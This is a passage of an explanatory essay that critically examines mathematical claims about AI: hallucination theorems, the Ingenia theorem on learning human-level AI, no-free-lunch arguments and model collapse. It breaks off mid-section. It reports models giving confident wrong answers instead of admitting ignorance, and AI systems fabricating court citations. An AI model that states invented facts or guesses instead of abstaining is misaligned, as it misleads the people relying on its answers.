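A program can compute *f*, so a model that gets every answer right exists, though it is not on the list. Xu and colleagues also proved that for every model there is a computable truth on which it makes errors. But no single computable truth produces errors in every model, because a program that computes that truth would itself be a model without errors.

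The constructed truth is also unrelated to real questions. If input 0 is "What is the capital of France?" and model 0 answers "Paris", the construction makes some other answer correct. Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable in reality because their formal world is part of the real one. But the theorem shows only that some possible truth, not necessarily the actual one, contradicts a given model.

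The paper does name some real tasks that no polynomial-time model can complete, such as listing every string of *n* characters made from two symbols. Under its definition, however, a model that replies "that list is too long to print" is hallucinating, because *f* allows only one output. According to the discussion section, a model that never answers never hallucinates, which fits the formal definition only if "I don't know" is exempt.

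Xu and colleagues also exempt models that receive information about *f* from anything other than training examples, such as a database, a search engine or a calculator. ChatGPT already had such tools when the paper appeared. The exemption is broader than the mathematics justifies, since a model with a fixed calculator and a fixed database is still a computer program, and diagonalisation still produces an *f* that this program gets wrong. The exemption is justified if the database contains facts taken from *f* itself, as a useful database would.

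### Infinitely many errors that almost never occur

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) notes that Wikipedia and a journalist's article saying that hallucinations "can't be stopped" had presented such theorems as fundamental limits. The paper accepts the mathematics and strengthens it by showing that, if the truth need not be computable, a single truth can make every computable model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

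But an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. Suppose half of the questions users ask have one character, a quarter have two, an eighth have three, and so on. There are infinitely many possible questions with more than 20 characters, but they make up less than one in a million of the questions users ask, so a model could fail on all of them and almost nobody would notice.

Suzuki and colleagues proved that some training method can make the probability of a hallucination as small as desired, whatever the truth is. Their definition of hallucination allows a question to have more than one acceptable answer. For example, a model asked whether a certain mathematical hypothesis is true may reply that the standard axioms neither prove nor disprove it. The result requires that there are enough training examples, that the training questions are sampled independently from the same distribution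 as users' questions, and that every training answer is acceptable.

The program in the proof memorises every training question with its answer and returns empty text for any other question. It therefore fails on infinitely many questions, but with enough training data, users hardly ever ask one of them.

Even for an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, the formula in the proof calls for more than 10^30 examples. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that this is an enormous number and say that they only wanted to test what the diagonal argument implies. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect real models to stop hallucinating. It does show that a model can make infinitely many errors without making them frequently, so frequent errors must be caused by the data or the algorithms.

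### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a different, statistical argument that does address how often models make errors after pretraining. Its theorem depends on *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. A language model is calibrated if, for every probability *z*, the statements it generates with probability *z* have an average probability of *z* in ordinary text.

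The theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, such as who ate what for lunch, when and where. Someone who has not read about a particular lunch cannot deduce its details. Arithmetic is different because a rule determines whether 17 is less than 252,395.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million true statements about lunches. Twenty million facts appear once each, and another ten million appear eight times each. The facts that appear once make up two thirds of the distinct facts but only 20% of the statements, and the theorem uses the share of statements. A method that goes back to Alan Turing takes this 20% as an estimate of the probability that the next statement will contain a fact not yet in the training text.

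About 20% of a calibrated model's lunch statements must therefore describe lunches that it has never read about. The model cannot distinguish the real ones from the imaginary ones, and there are countless imaginary lunches for every real one, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

With at least 99% probability, the theorem guarantees that

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − *C* − 300 · (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*,

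where *M* is the share of training statements whose fact appears once, *C* measures how far the model is from calibration, and *n* is the number of statements. If false lunches outnumber true ones by a million to one, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.0007. A perfectly calibrated model then hallucinates in at least 19.9% of its lunch statements.

A model that only repeats lunches from its training text makes no errors. It gives no probability to new lunches, while a calibrated model gives them 20%. Its *C* is therefore at least about 0.2, and the lower bound vanishes. The theorem thus describes a conflict between predicting text well and stating only facts. Kalai and Vempala write that it should "*not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". They point out that OpenAI's later training of GPT-4, done partly to reduce hallucinations, also made the model less calibrated.

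The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that there is no prompt, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala concede that the minimum rate might be lower for real text, which has many facts per document. The theorem also doesn't explain invented books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Most real titles appear many times in the training text, so there is no statistical need to invent any. Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as a model's limited capacity.

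### From recognising errors to making them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalised this result to models that receive prompts and may reply "I don't know". Their main idea is that writing only valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Imagine a test in which half the texts are valid samples from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a text if it gives the text a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors, and rejects the text otherwise. If *V* is the number of valid texts and *c* is the share of test texts that the model classifies wrongly, then when it writes text itself,

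error rate ≥ 2*c* − *V*/*E* − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration at just one point. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the texts it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof looks separately at the two ways to fail the test:

- **The model accepts an error.** Each possible error makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test. The model writes an accepted error with a probability above 1/*E*, which is more than twice as much.
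- **The model rejects valid text.** If the rejected valid texts make up a share *r* of the training distribution, they make up *r*/2 of the test. The model must give rejected texts a total probability of at least *r* − δ. Valid texts can use up at most *V*/*E* of this, because there are at most *V* of them and each has a probability of at most 1/*E*. The remaining *r* − *V*/*E* − δ must go to errors.

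Adding the two cases gives the inequality. One example is questions about people's birthdays that are not in the training text. The model can only guess which dates are valid, so *c* is about one half. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". In the version of the theorem with prompts, *V*/*E* becomes 2/364, so a model with δ near zero gives a wrong date more than 99% of the time. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. But if the training text always gives a date, that model's δ is 1, so the lower bound is below zero.

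Suppose again that 20% of 100 million statements, now about a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar people, contain a birthday that appears only once. A calibrated model then errs on at least 18% of questions about their birthdays, and Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that errs on at most 20.1%. The 2023 formula gives no useful bound here, because the 300/364 term alone exceeds 0.2.

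Pretraining tends to make δ small. It minimises cross-entropy, and if a model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the cross-entropy. A model at a minimum should therefore have δ close to zero.

The inequality also covers errors that a better model would avoid. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Its input consists of tokens such as "EEP", not single letters. DeepSeek-R1 spells out the word in its chain of thought and counts correctly.

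### Why finished models still guess

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for *base models*, which have only been pretrained. A system could avoid hallucinating by answering only what it can find in a fixed database of questions and answers or work out with a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Further training could in principle move a language model toward this behavior, so Kalai and colleagues also ask why models still hallucinate after that training.

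"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that the usual tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests it examines give no credit for either "I don't know" or a wrong answer. A random guess at a birthday is right one time in 365, so it scores about 0.003 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores. The paper proves that abstaining is never the best strategy under such grading.

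*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that each question should state a confidence target *t* and that a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a target of 75%, an error loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure of its answer has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is −0.2 points, so it should abstain. Vempala (2025), in a talk of the same title, presents this kind of scoring as a way to eliminate hallucinations.

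The statement about the best strategy is a very simple theorem. The claim that finished models hallucinate because of such tests is a hypothesis about how companies train them, so it needs empirical evidence.

### A proof of inevitability, according to the press

Many readers took the 2025 paper to mean the opposite of what it says about finished models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reported that, according to OpenAI, language models "will always hallucinate". A university guide, IIT Library's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, concludes that "LLM hallucinations are inevitable". It cites the paper and a news story headlined "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws".

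*LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate* (Voss, 2026) cites a "2025 mathematical proof" that hallucinations cannot be eliminated under current architectures. That description does not fit the work of Kalai and colleagues, whose analysis does not depend on the architecture and allows a model to abstain.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for the public, lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". The same page may have added to the confusion by saying that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. Such questions limit how many a model can get right, but they do not force it to give wrong answers.

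### A claim about scaling

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that hallucination is one of five limits that no increase in model size, data or computation can overcome. It states that "LLM failures scale with capability". The other four limits concern long texts, reasoning, document retrieval and images.

The paper's first theorem is the diagonal result of Xu and colleagues. The second states that each model errs on infinitely many inputs, but the printed proof has a mistake. At each input *k*, the proof chooses a true answer that differs from the output of one model, the one whose number is the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so the proof guarantees only one error per model. The theorem is still true, and going through the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would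 repair the proof, because each model would then come up infinitely often.

Mohsin and colleagues conclude from this theorem that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". Suzuki and colleagues had already shown why this conclusion does not follow. Another theorem uses the halting problem, covered in a later section, and requires the model to answer yes or no every time.

They also give a formula for how much data a model needs to learn *m* unrelated yes-or-no facts. To keep the error rate below ε, with a chance *q* of failing, the number of examples must be at least proportional to (*m*/ε²) · log(*m*/*q*). This formula cannot be right in the simplest case, where every example is correct and each fact is equally likely to come up. A program that memorises the examples has probably seen every fact after about *m* · ln(*m*/*q*) of them. For 1,000 facts and a 1% chance of missing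 any, that is about 11,500 examples. With ε at 1%, the formula's 1/ε² factor multiplies the requirement by 10,000.

A finite model cannot store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, but it can answer "I don't know" when asked about those it has not stored. None of these theorems shows how the error rate changes with a model's size, so they cannot establish where scaling stops helping.

The papers differ partly because they count different things as hallucinations:

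| Paper | What counts as a hallucination | Does "I don't know" count? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Any output other than the single right one | Yes, by the formal definition | For every model, some possible truth makes it err |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Any output outside a set of acceptable ones | Only if it is outside the set | Errors can be infinite in number but negligible in probability |
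| Kalai and Vempala | A false statement about a fact without a pattern | No | A calibrated model has a minimum error rate |
| Kalai and colleagues | A plausible falsehood | No | Errors in recognising valid text imply errors in writing it |

### Measured rates in 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and gives the share on which it states a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quotes these results from June:

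| Model | Wrong answer | Admits not knowing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 64% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% | 72% |

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a much lower figure for November, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The figure comes from a newer version of the test, so it is not strictly comparable with the June figures. If both versions define the hallucination rate the same way, Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions.

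The diagonal argument applies equally to all six models, since each is a computer program, and it is consistent with a hallucination rate of either 4% or 94%. The statistical minimum does not apply directly to any of them, because all six were trained further after pretraining. Even for their base models, nobody outside the companies could calculate the minimum without knowing how often each fact appears in the training text.

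A model with a low hallucination rate can still make many errors, though. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 90 of the other 100, for a rate of 90%. Another answers only 200 correctly and guesses wrongly on 240 of the other 800. Its rate is 30%, although it makes more than twice as many false statements. A model that never answers has a rate of zero.

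The June results do not support a simple rule about size or capability either. The blog post argues against bigger models because GLM-5.2, with 753 billion weights, guessed much less than DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion. But the two models also differ in training, so the gap may not be due to size. Fable 5 guessed much less than GPT-5.5 despite scoring higher on the general ability index that the post cites, so failures did not grow with capability between those two models.

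Models also make errors that none of these theorems requires. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, December 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. The argument about facts that appear only once doesn't explain errors in simple arithmetic, which follows a rule. Invented legal citations may be another example. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Court decisions often appear in many places, and a system that looked up each citation before giving it could leave out any it didn't find.

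## The proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

In September 2024, Radboud University in the Netherlands announced a proof that artificial general intelligence (AGI) with human-level cognition is "impossible". ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever* repeated the announcement in English. The Dutch-language trade site Computable quoted Olivia Guest, one of the researchers, as saying that natural resources would run out long before machine learning came close to such a system.

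The paper is more careful than the announcement. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that AGI is possible in principle, because they assume that human thinking is a form of computation. By AGI they mean a system that, like a person, can apply any of its beliefs to any new problem. They claim that creating AGI by machine learning is intractable, and they expect no success within the next few decades. They call their result the *Ingenia theorem*, after an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia. The proof works, but for a different problem from the one in the announcement.

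### Dr. Ingenia's task

Dr. Ingenia collects examples of human behaviour. Each example is a pair (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is something a person did in it. Both are strings of zeros and ones, and a situation has up to *n* bits. The examples come from a probability distribution *D*. The engineer's problem, *AI-by-Learning*, is then:

- **Given:** a whole number *K* and a way of drawing examples from *D*.
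- **Task:** find a program of length at most *K* which, with probability at least δ(*n*), responds in a human-like way more often than chance by at least ε(*n*).

If two of eight possible behaviours would be human-like in every situation, a random guess is right 25% of the time. The amounts δ and ε can be small, but they cannot shrink faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. With ε = 1/*n* and situations of 1,000 bits, a program that is right 25.1% of the time is good enough.

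The number *K* represents the memory available for the program. Dr. Ingenia also has advantages that no real engineer has. The examples contain no errors or sampling bias, Dr. Ingenia can use any present or future learning method, and a suitable program is certain to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that the real task must be harder than this one, so if this one is intractable, the real one is too.

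### From coin tosses to human behaviour

The proof relies on a problem that has nothing to do with people. In *Perfect-vs-Chance*, someone provides a source of examples, each consisting of an *n*-bit string and a label, 0 or 1. They also give a number *k* and promise that one of two things is true:

- Some fast program of length at most *k* always predicts the label.
- No program of length at most *k*, however slow, predicts the label with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^*c*), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

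For *c* = 1/2 and *n* = 10,000, the second case allows an advantage over coin tossing of less than 10^−30. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that deciding which case applies is NP-hard, even though the cases are so far apart. The result answered a question open for about three decades. Hirahara's proof uses random choices, so a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP. The Ingenia theorem therefore depends on the unproved assumption that no such randomised method exists.

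Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a solution to AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method *M* solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any source from Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set *K* = *k*.
3. Run *M* many times on new examples. Each run produces a program.
4. Test every program on further examples and keep the most accurate one.
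5. If its accuracy is clearly above one half, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, each run of *M* finds a program that beats chance with probability at least δ. If δ is 1%, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 0.00004. If no short program beats chance, no run can produce one. A million test examples are enough to distinguish 51% accuracy from 50%, since luck typically shifts the measured accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. The five steps therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, so *M* cannot exist if NP-hard problems have no fast randomised solution.

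### Two meanings of *D*

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identifies a gap in step 2. The argument is about a method that learns from human behaviour, but step 2 gives this method examples from an arbitrary source. The method may work well on human behaviour and fail on those examples, in which case the remaining steps solve nothing. The proof uses the letter *D* for both distributions, which makes the switch hard to notice.

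According to Guerzhoy, the paper's appendix requires *M* to succeed "regardless of the distribution". The proof is valid with that requirement, but AI-by-Learning then means learning any efficiently computable rule from examples, which theorists have regarded as infeasible since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published a version of Guerzhoy's critique in 2026.

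The proof does not depend on any property of human behaviour. One could replace the situations with photographs and the behaviours with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and the same argument would prove that no method can learn to classify them. Yet in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a network that did. Guerzhoy's simpler example is deciding whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is certainly learnable. Guerzhoy concedes that ImageNet is not the whole of human vision. But van Rooij and colleagues apply their conclusion to perception as well as to thought as a whole, and one learnable task is enough to show that the proof is not specific to the task it names.

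The theorem shows that for every fast learning method, there is some source of examples on which it fails. To support the announcement, the theorem would have to show that every fast method fails on one particular source, human behaviour. Guerzhoy compares the announcement's reasoning to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because logic puzzles are NP-hard in general. Some puzzles are easy because of their structure, for example when every clue involves at most two facts.

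The problem also appears in the low standard of success that van Rooij and colleagues adopted to make the theorem stronger. Suppose the situation is a piece of English text and the behaviour is the next word. If 500 out of 50,000 words would be natural at any given point, chance is 1%. The word "the" makes up about 5% of English text, so a program that always outputs "the" is right at least 5% of the time, however long the text is. Any learner that counts words will find this program, which is useless but meets the formal requirement. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing AI systems must fall short of the standard in their theorem, but that conclusion is false for this simple version of human behaviour.

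Hirahara's hard sources are also quite unlike the data companies train on. Whenever a perfect program exists in his construction, the label is the XOR of certain bits of the string, as in the parity tasks with secret positions. Solving linear equations is a fast way to find a set of positions that fits the examples, but it is hard to decide whether a *short* program can describe such a set. Marking each of the *n* positions as "in" or "out" takes only *n* bits, so the problem is no longer hard if *K* is slightly larger than *n*. The proof therefore relies on cases where the program must be roughly the same length as the situation it reads, or shorter.

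Language models are in the opposite position, since a trillion 16-bit weights take up 16 trillion bits, while a window of 256,000 tokens, at 18 bits per token, holds fewer than 5 million. But Hirahara notes that learning efficient rules is hard even without a tight limit on their length, if certain assumptions behind cryptography are true. That argument, too, concerns the worst possible source of examples, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is such a source.

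### What a repair would need

Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is learnable, only that nobody has proved the opposite. He describes three obstacles to a better proof.

A proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of it, and none exists. Van Rooij and colleagues describe *D* in words and require only that it come from some computation. Human behaviour is varied, but it has too much structure to be practically arbitrary. For instance, a model of people's chess moves has to reflect the rules of chess, and people rarely write strings of random characters.

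Even a perfect definition would create a difficulty, because NP-hardness is a property of problems with infinitely many cases and there is only one human species. If *D* is always the same, a "learning method" could ignore the examples and print the right program, which takes almost no time. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that this program exists. Nobody knows how to write it, but NP-hardness doesn't measure that kind of difficulty. A repaired theorem would have to cover a family of possible human behaviours and show that the family contains hard cases.

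Another approach is to look for a human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People with pen and paper can carry out complicated algorithms, including encryption. If someone encrypts messages by adding a secret list of random digits to them, no method can learn to predict the result from the messages alone. But another person couldn't predict it either, so a system that fails at this task is no less human-like. Guerzhoy adds that an algorithm may be much easier to learn if the data include the written intermediate steps, as happened with parity. And if the training data include Python code for every algorithm that people use, learning to imitate them is probably feasible. In any case, the success condition in AI-by-Learning is an average over all situations, so failure on a rare kind of behaviour would hardly affect it.

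The remaining obstacle to the proof is inductive bias, such as the tendency of transformers to learn less sensitive functions. The *convolutional* network that succeeded on ImageNet applies the same small filters to every part of an image. This suits photographs because an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. A proof about AGI would have to show that no feasible method has a bias that suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy allows that people may never find such a method, but he argues that this would be a fact about our particular world, so a proof would need evidence about that world.

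### Sixteen functions and no free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert published in 1996, states that if every possible rule is equally likely, all learning methods are equally good at predicting cases they have not seen.

An example with two-bit inputs is small enough to check by hand. There are four inputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a rule labels each one 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules. Suppose a learner sees the correct labels for the first three inputs and has to predict the label of 11. Each row of the table shows one possible set of these three labels and the two rules that fit them.

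| Labels of 00, 01, 10 | Rule if 11 has label 0 | Rule if 11 has label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | *x* AND *y* |
| 0, 0, 1 | *x* AND NOT *y* | *x* |
| 0, 1, 0 | *y* AND NOT *x* | *y* |
| 0, 1, 1 | *x* XOR *y* | *x* OR *y* |
| 1, 0, 0 | neither *x* nor *y* | *x* equals *y* |
| 1, 0, 1 | NOT *y* | *x* OR NOT *y* |
| 1, 1, 0 | NOT *x* | *y* OR NOT *x* |
| 1, 1, 1 | not both *x* and *y* | always 1 |

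Whatever the learner predicts in a given row, it is right for one rule and wrong for the other, so it is right for exactly eight of the 16 rules. This is true whether it predicts the most common label so far or the least common. More computing power would not help, because the three labels contain no information about the fourth. The theorem differs from the Ingenia theorem, in which the examples may contain enough information but no fast method can extract it.

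The same argument works for any number of inputs, but it depends entirely on giving every rule equal weight. With ten bits there are 1,024 inputs and 2^1,024 rules. Fewer than 2^1,000 of those rules, or less than one in 16 million, have a description shorter than 1,000 bits. Nearly all the rest are effectively long lists of random answers. Averaging over all rules therefore means averaging over possible worlds in most of which past answers don't help predict new ones, and a person couldn't learn anything in those worlds either.

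The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists the theorem and its counterpart for optimisation alongside results on undecidability. François Chollet, who created the Keras software for neural networks, cited the theorem in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because no method beats chance over all possible problems. That is true if "general" means good at every possible problem, but people lack general intelligence in that sense too, and Chollet himself described human intelligence as specialised. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a machine cannot match people on real-world problems.

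Micah Goldblum and colleagues developed this reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). They argued that real data are far simpler than randomly chosen data, meaning that a much shorter program can reproduce them, and that neural networks are biased toward this simplicity. In their experiments, language models were more likely to generate simple sequences even before training, when their weights were random. Networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated fields. One general method may therefore suit many real problems, although none suits all conceivable ones.

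The experiments with parity show that the argument from simplicity has limits. Parity has a very short program, yet transformers rarely learn it in a form that works on longer strings, so the functions that are simple for a transformer are not always those with the shortest programs. An encryption method also has a short program, and its output is meant to be infeasible to predict. The argument answers the no-free-lunch theorem, but it does not prove that current networks can learn human-level ability.

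### Who has to prove what

Van Rooij and colleagues place one restriction on *D*, which, according to Guerzhoy, both the paper and a post on X by Iris van Rooij treat as significant. The distribution must be *samplable in polynomial time*, which means that some fast program can generate examples from it. This excludes the most irregular distributions covered by the no-free-lunch theorem. If human thinking is an efficient computation, human behaviour meets the condition. The condition also admits hard cases, such as strings of gibberish and the outputs of encryption programs, but that does not make human behaviour hard to learn.

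The paper's other main argument is about the burden of proof. Some companies have claimed that AGI is inevitable and close. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that anyone who calls the success of a search inevitable must have a feasible procedure that provably finds what they are looking for, and nobody has presented one. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof of inevitability. This argument is a fair answer to anyone who treats AGI as a certainty, and it doesn't depend on the Ingenia theorem.

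The argument does not refute people who merely expect AGI because of past progress. In 2011 nobody had proved that a network would learn to classify ImageNet, but that was no reason to think it impossible. The paper's forecast also goes beyond its theorem. NP-hardness is asymptotic and does not give a size at which a problem becomes infeasible, so it cannot show what will happen in the next few decades.

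Van Rooij and colleagues add that impressive AI systems are "decoys", and that anyone who finds a system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Careful tests often reveal differences between AI systems and people, and the warning is useful for psychologists who want to replace human participants with language models. But the evidence for those differences comes from the tests, and the theorem adds nothing to it.

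Human-like behaviour is also different from human-level ability. A chess program can beat every person without choosing the moves that people choose. Developers now train language models partly by rewarding correct answers, which can lead to methods that appear in no human example. Even a valid proof that machines cannot learn to imitate people would therefore not show that they cannot learn to match human ability.

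### Evolution and P ≠ NP

In his later work on sceptical arguments, Guerzhoy questions the assumption that P ≠ NP. Suppose someone argues that producing creatures with human-level language is intractable if P ≠ NP. On a physicalist view, evolution is a physical process that produced such creatures, so according to Guerzhoy either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. The second option is consistent, because observers would exist only on a planet where the event happened. But Guerzhoy finds it much harder to believe than P = NP, which is a minority position among theorists. A sceptic who simply assumes P ≠ NP may therefore be begging the question.

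A simpler way out is to give up the premise that producing such creatures is intractable. P ≠ NP implies only that an NP-hard problem has no method that is fast in all cases, and evolution needed to succeed in one. Human existence therefore suggests that this case was feasible even if the general problem is hard, and is hardly evidence that P = NP. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a related situation in which AI provides most of the practical benefits that people expected from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbreakable.

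The argument from evolution counts against the broader claim in the paper's abstract, that creating systems with human-level cognition is intrinsically intractable. If "creating" includes every physical process, evolution has already done it. Restricting the claim to machine learning from human data avoids this objection, but the claim then again requires a proof about that particular data. The argument does not directly refute the Ingenia theorem, because evolution did not learn from recorded examples of human behaviour. It worked by variation and selection over billions of years, on an entire planet, and a process that is feasible on that scale may still require far more time and resources than an engineer has.

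## Proofs that models trained on their own output collapse

The Ingenia theorem is about machines that learn from human behaviour, while other theorems are about models trained on text written by models. Such training is becoming more common as AI output fills the web. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024) that it can ruin a model, an effect they called *model collapse*. In 2026 a preprint applied similar mathematics to machines that improve themselves, and a blog post retold it under the title "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!" The theorems describe models that learn from their own output with little or no outside correction, so they do not cover self-training in which something outside the model checks the output.

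### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose people's heights follow a bell curve with some mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). A program draws *n* samples from the curve, calculates their mean and variance, and uses them to define a new curve. It then repeats the process on the new curve, without returning to the original data.

The variance tends to shrink because samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. If the true mean is 178 cm and the samples are 170 and 180, the average squared distance is 34 from the true mean but only 25 from the samples' own mean of 175. On average, each generation multiplies the variance by 1 − 1/*n*. With *n* = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations and less than 0.01% after 1,000.

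Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. The expected variance then stays constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the actual variance still tends to zero with probability 1. Both can be true because a few runs with very large variances keep the average up. For example, if a number rises or falls by half with equal probability, its expected value doesn't change, but one rise and one fall leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of it. With the correction and *n* = 100, a typical run still loses almost two thirds of its variance in 100 generations. The mean also drifts, and its expected squared shift over those 100 generations equals the original variance.

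Language models can lose rare words in a similar way. If a word happens not to occur in one generation's sample, a model that copies the sample's frequencies will never produce it again.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long collapse takes. For the bell curve, the number of generations grows roughly in proportion to *n*. A word that occurs λ times in the original text survives *k* generations with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/*k*), so a word that occurs 1,000 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 1,000 generations. Sampling alone would take a very long time to ruin a model that trains on trillions of words.

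Shumailov and colleagues saw damage much sooner in a real language model, Meta's small OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement for the whole data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The first model had a perplexity of 34 (lower is better), and later generations were 20 to 28 points worse. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

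Finite samples are only one source of error in such an experiment. A network may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best weights. The experiment also used *beam search* to generate text. This method looks for highly probable continuations, so it favoured common wording from the start. The result is good evidence that carelessly training a model on generated text harms it, but it does not show how quickly models would degrade under other training methods.

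### Replacing the data or adding to it

In the bell-curve example, each generation's samples replace the previous data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens when developers instead keep the real data and add each generation's output to it. They proved that, for a model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, the error then stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow.

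This is because the new batch in generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so its random error enters the model with weight 1/*i* and adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. The table compares this with two other methods, with the first model's squared error set to 1.

| Training data | Squared error after *i* generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest batch | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 100 |
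| Only the latest model's output, but *i* times as much | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | 5.2 |
| The real data and all later batches | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … | 1.63 |

The last sum never exceeds 1.65. The middle one grows without limit, though very slowly, so more synthetic data is not enough by itself.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, trained on children's stories. Each generation got worse when model output replaced the earlier data, but error stayed steady or fell when the output was added to that data. The models trained on accumulated data also received more training steps, which may explain part of the reduction. With an image model, accumulating data only slowed the damage, and generated faces lost details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so text from a stronger model can be good training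 data.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes another remedy from the literature, adding new real data in every round. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), many studies have found that keeping the original data limits the error. But *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes collapse as highly sensitive to even small amounts of synthetic data. The disagreement may be partly about the definition of collapse. In their theorem, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only if the error grows without limit, so a model can avoid collapse and still be worse than one trained on real data alone. In their straight-line example, every later generation is worse than the first, so the theorem shows that collapse is not inevitable but does not show that a model can improve itself.

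### When the outside signal fades

Hector Zenil of King's College London addressed self-improvement directly in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, a preprint from January 2026. A revised version has the title *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026). Zenil writes *P* for the true distribution of the data and *Q*ₜ for the model's distribution after *t* rounds. The training data in each round are the mixture

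αₜ*P* + (1 − αₜ)*Q*ₜ,

where αₜ is the share of fresh signal from outside. The next model is the one that fits this mixture with the lowest cross-entropy.

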